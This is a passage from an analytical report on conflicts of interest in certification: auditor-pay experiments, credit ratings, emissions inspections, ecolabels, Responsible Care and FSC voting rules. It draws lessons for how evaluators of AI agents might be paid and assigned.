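The gap of eight percentage points is modest, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the client was imaginary and had no fees to offer. The auditors were also probably more careful than usual, because they had just signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

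In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties, worked in groups of four. A buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a company. After advising their side, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and they earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The experts valued the company at $14 million, but sellers' agents still valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

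The way agents were paid had no significant effect on these private valuations, and neither did how well they knew their clients, which a third experiment tested. Moore and colleagues infer that the relationship with a client matters more than the money. This inference is uncertain because each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents had also argued for one side before they judged, so they are more like a certifier that has helped a developer prepare its AI agent than an auditor with no prior relationship with the developer.

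Back-checks and fines can deter an auditor who knows that a reading is false, but they have less effect on one who sincerely believes a generous verdict, since that auditor sees nothing to correct. Keeping auditing separate from consulting, and having someone other than the client choose the auditor, could help with both deliberate and unnoticed bias.

### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest is cheaper than removing it, and bodies such as ICANN rely partly on disclosure. In 2005 Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure with jars of coins. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar and earned money for accuracy. Advisers with a better view of the jar suggested a value, and in some groups they earned more if the volunteer guessed too high. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that these advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers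 knew about the conflict. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough, so disclosure reduced their earnings and raised the advisers'. In a later version with house prices, disclosure also left the people receiving advice worse off.

Advisers seem to exaggerate for two reasons. Some expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate. Others feel that a disclosure has freed them from responsibility, and participants in a follow-up study did judge misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. A smaller group held back because they feared that an informed listener would dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

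Disclosure can also pressure the person receiving the advice. In another experiment, advisers gained only if a chooser picked the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of choosers who didn't know about the conflict of interest took it, compared with 81% of those whose adviser had disclosed the conflict. The choosers who had been told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, so it probably matters little to a shop that reads a certificate on a website. The certifier's sense that it has given fair warning could still be a problem.

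Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews American laws that publicize drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, but a federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Cain warns in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers may also rearrange their affairs to avoid disclosure, even if this leaves them somewhat worse off.

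People gave less weight to advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they also saw an opinion from someone without one, but only under nearly ideal conditions. A shop would learn very little from a note on the refund agent's certificate saying only that the developer paid for the audit. The note would be more useful next to the result of an independent back-check.

### From factories to AI evaluators

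Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign, with 42 audit firms working in the sample in the trial's first year and more wanting to join the new system than it could use. If only five organizations can test an advanced AI agent and three developers supply most of the work, random assignment will keep sending the same evaluators back to the same developers. An evaluator might then go easy on a developer in the hope of getting other work from it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit complex agents, but they would also give evaluators more time to grow close to the developers they audit.

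One possible advantage of having few evaluators is that each has a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues make this point about concentrated audit markets, but add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

Back-checks would work best for scripted tests. A second evaluator can run the same attempted frauds on the same version of the refund agent and compare the results, much as a second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading. A judgment that an agent is safe enough to handle unfamiliar requests is harder to back-check, because two honest experts may disagree. Such judgments resemble the ambiguous accounting cases, where professionals leaned toward the client. The back-checkers would also need to be independent of the evaluators they check, which is difficult in a small field where people move between the same few employers.

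The laboratory results are better evidence that these biases exist than of how large they would be among AI evaluators. The volunteers who acted as agents may have been more biased than evaluators would be, because they had no professional standing to lose, or less biased, because no client supplied 40% of their income. The study of Big Four auditors is the closest match, and it provides no evidence that expertise removes these biases.

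Gujarat's plants were also legally required to submit an audit and risked closure if they didn't, yet about 30% failed to submit one in a given year. Duflo and colleagues think these included especially dirty plants. If AI certification is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can go without a certificate. Proposals to pool AI developers' fees and assign evaluators centrally would have to make certification either compulsory or valuable enough that developers with weak agents still apply.

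## Statistical studies of who pays the auditor

Gujarat's regulator let researchers assign auditors at random, but regulators seldom do. Most other evidence comes from markets where payment or competition changed for reasons unrelated to the research. Researchers can compare verdicts before and after the change, or compare places with and without it, but something else that changed at the same time could explain the difference.

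### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds from AAA to D (default), once sold their ratings to investors, who could pass them on to others for free. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that agencies switched to charging bond issuers at about the time cheap photocopying spread.

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In between, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about 20%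 of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain the rise, because it would have lifted Moody's ratings too. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

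But the higher ratings may have been better informed, since an issuer may share nonpublic information with an agency it pays. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones. Both findings could be right, since an agency might learn more about all its clients and still favor the most valuable ones. Similarly, the refund agent's developer might share internal logs only with a certifier it had hired. That is a reason to guarantee certifiers access by contract or law, whoever pays them.

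Later studies test whether favorable ratings were deserved. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than similar firms but didn't default less often. Ownership also seems to matter. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's was more favorable than S&P to companies in which these two investors had important holdings, and more so where the holdings were larger or older. A certifier of AI agents would have the same conflict of interest if its investors also owned shares in developers.

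Generous ratings can also bring an agency more business. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* reports that Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency, both gained fees and market share when a recalibration of their ratings gave clients better grades.

Having investors pay for ratings again wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Many funds are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, and banks and insurers must set aside more capital against risky ones, so an investor who wants a risky bond's higher interest may prefer a generous rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A shop could likewise prefer a lenient certifier if an online marketplace accepted only certified refund agents and the shop only wanted access.

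### A third agency enters

Becker and Milbourn studied how ratings from S&P and Moody's changed as Fitch grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), S&P and Moody's rated about one firm in five a step higher. Controlling for each firm's finances and other fixed characteristics reduced the estimate to about one firm in nine.

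The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. These figures come from one version of the analysis, but the ratings also explained less of the difference in bond yields where competition was stronger.

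Becker and Milbourn think the more likely cause is that competition made a good reputation less valuable, as in the models of leniency. Shopping for the best rating probably wasn't the cause, because an issuer can't easily suppress a bad grade. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, even if the issuer refuses to pay.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had instead grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. They found that accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch had grown fastest. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) poses a more serious challenge. It used the same measure of competition but adjusted for unobserved industry effects, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

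Evidence from other kinds of rating is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another rival, DBRS, gained share. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market with a single established agency. The case that competition corrupts bond ratings is therefore weaker than the case that having issuers pay raised them.

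### What issuer payment explains about 2008

The agencies gave top grades to many securities built from American mortgages that later collapsed. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) recounts that a congressional panel called the agencies an "essential cog in the wheel of financial destruction". The corporate bond studies don't measure how much issuer payment contributed to these failed ratings. Fitch was already well established in mortgage securities, so its growth can't be used as a comparison there. Issuers of these securities could also avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information, which made shopping for ratings much easier than it was for corporate bonds.

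The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings, arguing that even among mortgage securities, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but all the grades could still have been too high. A pension fund that may buy only investment-grade securities relies on the level of risk that grade implies, so a correct ranking doesn't protect it if the grades are inflated.

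Investors may not have pressed for accurate ratings either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle inspection is a simpler case, because the driver picks the station and nearly always wants a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could compete on leniency but not on price. Many also sold repairs, which were worth far more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

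Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this meant roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed got through.

Such a small effect could easily come from differences between neighborhoods, or from mechanics teaching each other how to cheat. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area. Pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby stations at the 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Competition also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations, or for newer cars, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as older stations. It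 is hard to think of a neighborhood difference that would produce all these patterns.

### A second station in Chile

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Chile's transport ministry decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market, and about half the markets have only one. The ministry set out to add competitors in 13 markets. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare results for the same vehicles and firms before and after a rival arrived.

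A new competitor raised a car's chance of passing at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the inspection rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected half as many polluting cars. The effect was strongest when the newcomer ended a monopoly, and further competitors added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had competition. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations.

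The ministry added competitors mainly because the number of vehicles was growing, so these markets may have been changing anyway. Following the same cars deals with much of this problem. The finding that air pollution rose by about 20% after competitors entered is less reliable, because growing traffic also pollutes. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new stations opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that firms knew a rival was coming and wanted a reputation for easy passes, but something else may also have been pushing pass rates up already.

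Their model shows why two stations might turn lenient even though both would earn more by staying strict. Suppose 60 drivers choose between two stations that each earn $30 per inspection. Leniency costs a station $8 per inspection in expected penalties. If only one station is lenient, it attracts 40 of the drivers. The table shows what one station earns.

| Its own choice | Rival is strict | Rival is lenient |
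|---|---|---|
| Strict | $900 | $600 |
| Lenient | $880 | $660 |

If each station is sure the other will be strict, neither gains by becoming lenient. But a station that thinks its rival is equally likely to be strict or lenient can expect $770 from leniency and $750 from strictness, so if both have this much doubt, both will be lenient.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single firm, chosen by public tender. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be under that arrangement. Their alternative is to assign drivers to stations and charge them for switching, which resembles Gujarat's assignment of auditors. Either remedy requires compulsory inspection and a ministry that can revoke a firm's concession.

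### Who audits the factory

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions a few weeks earlier. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites this case to show how little was known about the accuracy of the audits that many brands require of their suppliers.

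The researchers obtained records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so they could compare audits of the same factory. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary had paid than when the brand had. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

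Brands nearly always decided who paid. Interviews suggested that a factory's record didn't influence this choice, but a brand that makes its suppliers pay may also care less about what the auditors find. Short and colleagues treat payment as a control variable and focus on the auditors, so their study is weaker evidence on payment than the Gujarat trial.

The analysis adjusts for how many audits a factory had already had, since returning auditors might find fewer violations because the factory has fixed them. Short and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Auditors tend to look where they found problems last time, and they may grow friendly with managers. All the auditors worked for the same company, so the result suggests that sending different people can help even when the client keeps the same firm. That would be useful for AI agents if only a few organizations could test them. However,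 there was no back-check, so some teams may have reported more violations because they were quicker to call something a violation.

### When competition rewards strictness

Lytton argues that certifiers can compete without lowering their standards, and his main example is kosher food. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. Today more than 300 agencies certify kosher food in the United States. Food companies choose and pay these agencies, and Lytton judges their certificates highly reliable.

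Food companies had usually paid a local rabbi directly for inspections. The largest agency, the Orthodox Union, had them pay its central office instead, and the office gave inspectors a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. It also put its own symbol on packages, so shoppers knew whom to blame for a mistake. The leading agencies publish several alerts a month about products certified in error, and a trade association warns its members about certifiers that fall below common standards.

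Only about 8% of people who buy kosher food because it is kosher are religious Jews, but the most observant shoppers follow these alerts and warn others about careless agencies. Many of them believe that eating nonkosher food by mistake does lasting spiritual harm, so they do not want lenient certification.

Lytton acknowledges that no objective measure of kosher standards exists. Part of his evidence is that the Orthodox Union, whose symbol is on half a million products, investigates only about 500 suspicious uses of it a year and takes action in 50. The agency reports these figures itself, and they wouldn't show whether an inspector routinely missed violations. Food technology also helped, because a factory can spread the cost of occasional inspections over many thousands of packages, whereas kosher meat needs constant supervision, which made cheating profitable. The market is also concentrated,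 with the Orthodox Union's symbol on more than two-thirds of certified supermarket items. The success of kosher certification therefore fits Becker and Milbourn's view that reputation works best when competition is modest.

Lytton's other example, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), began testing building materials and electrical products for fire insurers in the 1890s. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, and the price was the same whether a product passed or failed. Insurers would cover a building only if it used UL-approved materials. They had money at stake and investigated fires themselves, so they were well placed to notice if UL became careless.

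In all these markets except factory auditing, the certified party usually chooses the certifier, so client choice alone can't explain why only some certifiers became lenient. The table compares who loses from a false pass and what they can do about it.

| Market | Who loses from a false pass | Can they detect and punish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | People who breathe the air | No, they don't choose the station and can't trace the pollution |
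| Corporate bonds | Investors | Partly, but defaults may come years later, and some investors want generous grades |
| Kosher food | Observant shoppers | Yes, they follow alerts and avoid symbols they distrust |
| Fire safety | Insurers and occupants | Yes, insurers investigate fires and can refuse coverage |

Competition is more likely to keep certifiers honest when the people who rely on a certificate lose from a false pass, can find out which certifier was careless, and buy enough of the product that its maker needs a certifier they trust. Stock analysts fit this pattern. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved analysts' work, and note that investors pay for this work indirectly and can soon check its short-term forecasts. Where the client benefits from leniency and the harm falls on people with no say, as with emissions tests, adding a certifier mainly gives the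 client another place to seek a pass.

Buyers of the refund agent could meet these conditions if an informed party acted for them. A small shop can't compare certifiers, but an insurer that covered losses from fraudulent refunds could, and it could refuse to cover agents with certificates it didn't trust. But like reputation, this would do little for customers whose valid claims the agent refused.

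## Comparisons across many certification schemes

A certificate's value depends on the auditor and on the whole scheme, which includes the standard, the rules for checking compliance, and the organization that runs both. Hundreds of schemes certify environmental claims, enough to compare industry-run schemes with the rest.

### Sponsors and written rules

An ecolabel is a seal that marks a product as better for the environment than its rivals. *The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2020) compared 189 ecolabels based in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Industry associations sponsored 41 of them, governments 31, and independent organizations, such as environmental groups and standard-setters, 117. The table shows the share of label managers who answered yes to each question about their label's rules.

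| Rule | Industry | Government | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply performance data | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| The sponsor assesses the label's impact | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| Products must improve over time | 44% | 61% | 62% |
| Third-party audits | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| Third-party certification | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Companies report how they correct failures | 68% | 65% | 80% |
| Audit or assessment reports are public | 24% | 36% | 38% |

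Darnall and colleagues conclude that independent sponsors have the strongest rules and industry the weakest, with governments in between. Independent labels beat industry labels by a statistically significant margin on four of the seven rules (impact, improvement, audits and certification). The evidence that independent labels also beat government labels is weak, because they are noticeably ahead on only two rules and neither gap is significant at the 5% level.

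A yes-or-no score can't show how demanding a rule is. A label that requires a 1% cut in energy use gets the same score as one that requires a 50% cut. Industry and independent labels differ most on assessing impact, which concerns the sponsor's own research rather than what companies must do. Managers could also answer yes to the question about correcting failures if their label only recommended reports on corrections. Nobody checked whether the sponsors enforced their rules.

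The survey received complete answers from only about half of the eligible labels, and from a smaller share of industry labels than of independent ones. Darnall and colleagues suspect that industry sponsors with weak rules chose not to take part, in which case the true gap is larger than the table shows. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it.

### Founders and good practice

Van der Ven (2015), in *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, used a finer measure. The study covers 123 ecolabelling organizations that worked across borders in 2013, nearly all that existed. Van der Ven took 38 recommendations from ten published guides to good practice, on matters such as penalties, transparency and independence from funders. Each organization got two points for following a recommendation fully, one for following it partly and none for ignoring it. Its score was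 its share of the available points. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.97 and averaged 0.54, and FSC scored highest.

The analysis estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. For an otherwise average organization, the estimates work out roughly as follows:

- If an environmental group founded it, its score rises from 0.54 to 0.69.
- If it is a registered nonprofit, its score rises to 0.61.
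- If it is private and not tied to a government, its score falls to 0.36.

The first and third effects nearly cancel out, so a private scheme founded by an environmental group would score about as well as a public one. Organizations whose labels appeared in more countries also scored higher, perhaps because they had more staff and money.

Industry funding made no significant difference to the overall score, which surprised van der Ven. The estimated score falls from 0.54 to about 0.50 with industry funding, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.59, so the true drop could be sizable. Industry-funded schemes did score significantly lower in two of the ten categories of good practice: rigor, which includes competent auditors and thorough checks, and the use of experts in writing standards. They did no worse on impartiality or on consulting outsiders. The ecolabel survey also found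 fewer third-party audits under industry sponsors. Someone judging an industry-run certifier should therefore probably look hardest at how it checks products, since a good policy on conflicts of interest costs much less than a good audit.

"Industry-funded" here means that companies or trade associations supplied more than half of a scheme's initial money. A scheme that began with a charitable grant but is now funded by fees from the companies it certifies would not count. The finding therefore concerns initial funders and provides little evidence about the client-pays model.

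Van der Ven also found no link between an organization's score and the number of rival labels it faced. This seems to conflict with the evidence from Chile's vehicle inspections, but that evidence shows what happened to verdicts when a rival arrived, while van der Ven compares written policies at a single date.

Van der Ven acknowledges another weakness of the score. It measures how an organization works, not what its standard requires, so two schemes with equal scores could have very different standards.

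### Do independent founders cause strict rules?

Founders who want a rigorous scheme may choose both an independent board and tough rules. Schemes with independent boards would then tend to have tougher rules even if the boards had no effect on them.

Suppose 50 schemes have founders who want rigor and 50 have founders who mainly want a label. In the first group, 40 schemes choose an independent board, and in the second, 10 do. Rigorous founders require third-party audits 80% of the time and the others 40%, whatever board they have. Then 36 of the 50 schemes with independent boards require audits (72%), compared with 24 of the 50 without (48%), a gap of 24 percentage points even though the boards had no effect. The observed gap between independent and industry ecolabels was 15 points.

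Van der Ven checked for one version of this problem. If newer organizations had become nonprofits to follow the guides, they should score higher than older ones, but van der Ven reports no such pattern. The check is not very reassuring, because newer organizations do score slightly higher in the fullest version of the analysis. It also couldn't detect founders who had wanted rigor from the start.

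Van der Ven later moved away from explanations based on who runs a label. According to its publisher's description, the book *Beyond Greenwash* argues that a label's credibility depends on which businesses use it, and that organizations serving large retailers make credible labels because those clients want protection from public criticism. If that is right, a certifier of AI agents might be fairly strict even with developers on its board if its clients are well known to the public, but would have less reason to be strict if they are not, however independent its board looked.

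### A code without penalties

The research on Responsible Care, an American chemical industry program, measures companies' behavior rather than their written rules. The industry's main trade association created the program in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%.

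All members of the association had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required continuing cuts in waste and pollution but didn't say how large the cuts should be. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement with a program to use less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

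King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using mandatory government emissions reports. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined the program were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than similar companies. Polluters had more to gain from the program's reputation, and nothing in the program kept them from joining.

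From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. This result is fragile, since it stops being statistically significant when King and Lenox control for fixed differences between companies. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

A comparison with the years before the program is more reliable. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. This gap remains after controlling for fixed differences between companies. Membership could have made companies complacent, but members could also have reported their emissions more carefully, or the program could have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members did improve, but the study gives no evidence that the program sped up their improvement.

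The program seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched participants with similar non-participants, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

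One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. A company would then have its own reasons to follow good advice about explosions.

### Adding outside auditors

Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared participating and non-participating plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

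The original codes suggest one explanation. If a standard requires only a pollution program, an auditor can truthfully confirm that the program exists while emissions stay the same. Outside auditing also did not by itself change the penalty for failure. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that the regulator was likely to punish.

King gives a more hopeful account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that successful programs often use third parties to check compliance and citing a government report that credits King's research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King also says that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. The later studies suggest that third-party checks achieve little without such pressure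 or threats.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other. The institute twice showed its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members therefore had good reason to take the institute's findings seriously, much as the threat of government enforcement disciplines the self-regulatory organization in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, which may explain some of the institute's success.

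The chemical industry still publishes favorable results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% and greenhouse gas intensity by 14% since 2017. The figures cover only members, so they can't show whether the program caused the cuts. Intensity is emissions relative to output, so it can fall while total emissions rise.

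### Who sits on the board

Unlike Responsible Care, multistakeholder bodies give outsiders a formal say in the rules. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 of them, including FSC and schemes for palm oil, clothing and mining. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, drew on ten years of work, including hundreds of interviews and a review of more than 1,500 pages of the bodies' procedures.

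Among the bodies that disclose who makes their main decisions, 98% include both industry and civil society, and 40% include governments. Only 13% include the people the standard is meant to protect, such as farm workers or communities near a mine. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a board that includes developers and a consumer charity but no customers whose valid claims were denied.

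MSI Integrity concludes that these bodies have failed to protect human rights. It says they can achieve good results while their corporate members want to change, but can do little once those members stop wanting to. It recommends using them for learning and building trust, and leaving the protection of rights to government regulation. It also points to schemes that workers design themselves and back with legally enforceable standards.

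The review can't show whether mixed boards help, because nearly all the bodies have one. Testing that would require a comparison with similar schemes that don't. A count of seats also leaves out how votes are divided, who can block a decision and who has time to prepare. For instance, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative is among MSI Integrity's 40 multistakeholder bodies, yet van der Ven uses it as an example of an industry-sponsored scheme.

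The two studies also reach very different conclusions about some of the same organizations. Four of van der Ven's five top scorers (FSC, Bonsucro, the Marine Stewardship Council and UTZ Certified) are among the 40 bodies that MSI Integrity considers unfit to protect human rights. Both conclusions could be correct, because a scheme can consult widely and publish its rules without being able to detect forced labor on a remote farm or compensate the workers.

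ISEAL's *Response to MSI Integrity report* defends the schemes. ISEAL is an association of sustainability schemes and wrote several of the guides behind van der Ven's score. It welcomes the review and agrees that standards can't replace regulation, but says the review could have done more to show how schemes differ. That criticism is fair, since an overall verdict on 40 bodies doesn't help anyone choose between them. ISEAL also points to a research site with more than 700 studies on the effects of sustainability standards and similar tools. It says the evidence shows that standards can prevent the worst practices, raise small farmers' profits and conserve tree cover. The number of studies doesn't show how many found a benefit, and ISEAL accepts that standards have limits in addressing complex problems such as human rights.

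ISEAL membership no longer guarantees that a scheme has been independently assessed against ISEAL's codes, although ISEAL points out that its members are assessed this way. ISEAL's *Correction to Fern publication on voluntary schemes recognised by EU RED* distinguishes "Community Members", which work together to improve their impact, from "Code Compliant" members, which also commit to follow its code. A buyer who sees that a scheme belongs to ISEAL would need to ask which kind of member it is.

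## The Forest Stewardship Council: balanced votes, auditors paid by clients

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives industry, environmental groups and social groups equal votes on its standard, but the companies that want a certificate choose and pay the auditors who apply it. It thus balances control of its standard much more carefully than control of its audits, which may help explain why van der Ven and MSI Integrity judged the FSC so differently.

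FSC began in 1993 with support from environmental groups, social groups and part of the wood industry. Its certificates now cover more than 160 million hectares of forest. Its standard sets rules for logging volumes, valuable habitats, workers' safety and the rights of Indigenous peoples.

### How members vote

FSC's highest authority is its general assembly, which normally meets every three years. Members vote there on motions to change FSC's policies or statutes. According to FSC's *Motions 2025*, a motion needs two seconders, one from each chamber the proposer doesn't belong to. Every motion therefore starts with at least one supporter in each chamber.

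FSC's *Statutes*, in a version last amended in 2014, divide the votes in three steps:

1. The environmental, social and economic chambers each get a third.
2. Within each chamber, members from the global North and the global South get half each.
3. Within each of the resulting six groups, individuals together get at most 10%, and organizations get the rest.

To pass, a motion needs more than half of the votes in every chamber and at least two-thirds overall. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must take part. Abstentions count toward this quorum but not toward the result. FSC kept these thresholds for its 2025 assembly. A chamber can't block a motion by staying away, because the statutes provide for a later ballot that needs no quorum.

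Members who can't attend may appoint another member as a proxy. One member can represent up to five organizations and any number of individuals, from any chamber. The lack of a limit on individuals matters less because they hold so little of the vote.

Members also elect a board of 12. Each chamber has four directors, two from the North and two from the South. Directors serve four-year terms, and half the seats come up for election every two years. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs seven votes, including at least two from each chamber. Certifiers and industry associations can vote in the economic chamber but can't sit on the board.

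Under the statutes, directors must also sign a conflict-of-interest declaration and "should abstain" where they have a conflict. The statutes don't require FSC to publish the declarations. In Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*, unnamed sources allege that some directors tried to sway decisions in favor of certain companies. Publishing the declarations would let outsiders check whether directors with a conflict had stayed out of a decision.

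### A thousand members

Suppose FSC has 1,000 members, of whom 600 are economic, 250 environmental and 150 social. If every member had an equal vote, the economic members could win any simple-majority vote on their own. Under the chamber system they hold a third of the votes, so even if they all agree, they are halfway to the two-thirds they need. Recruiting another thousand companies wouldn't increase their share, because the new members would split the same third.

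Suppose half of the economic members oppose a stricter rule and everyone else supports it. If votes within each chamber carry equal weight, the rule has the support of 700 of the 1,000 members and 83% of the weighted vote, but it fails because it lacks a majority in the economic chamber.

The number of members needed to block a motion can be much smaller, because members of a chamber don't have equal voting weight. Suppose the economic chamber has 200 Northern organizations, 50 Southern organizations, and 350 individuals spread over both regions. The Northern and Southern organizations each hold 45% of the chamber's votes as a group. If all 50 Southern organizations and 23 Northern ones vote no, these 73 members have just over half of the chamber's votes and can block a motion that the other 927 members support.

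The environmental and social chambers can block motions in the same way, so the system favors FSC's existing rules. Environmental groups can stop companies from weakening a strict standard, but companies can also block attempts to close a gap they profit from.

The balance also depends on members joining the right chamber. Only individuals and nonprofits with a suitable purpose may join the environmental and social chambers, and the board decides doubtful cases. A nonprofit that depended on timber companies for income could still pass as an environmental group unless someone looked closely at its finances.

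### Bali, 2022

Three motions that failed at the October 2022 assembly in Bali show how these rules work in practice. The table gives the votes, as published in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali* by Earthsight, a nonprofit that investigates environmental crime.

| Motion | Proposal | Overall support | Support in the economic chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Change the culture at FSC's headquarters, starting with an independent review of staff roles | 52% | 29% |
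| 30 | Track certified wood through the supply chain | 74% | 46% |
| 54 | Require companies that advertise a supply-chain certificate to handle some certified wood | 69% | 26% |

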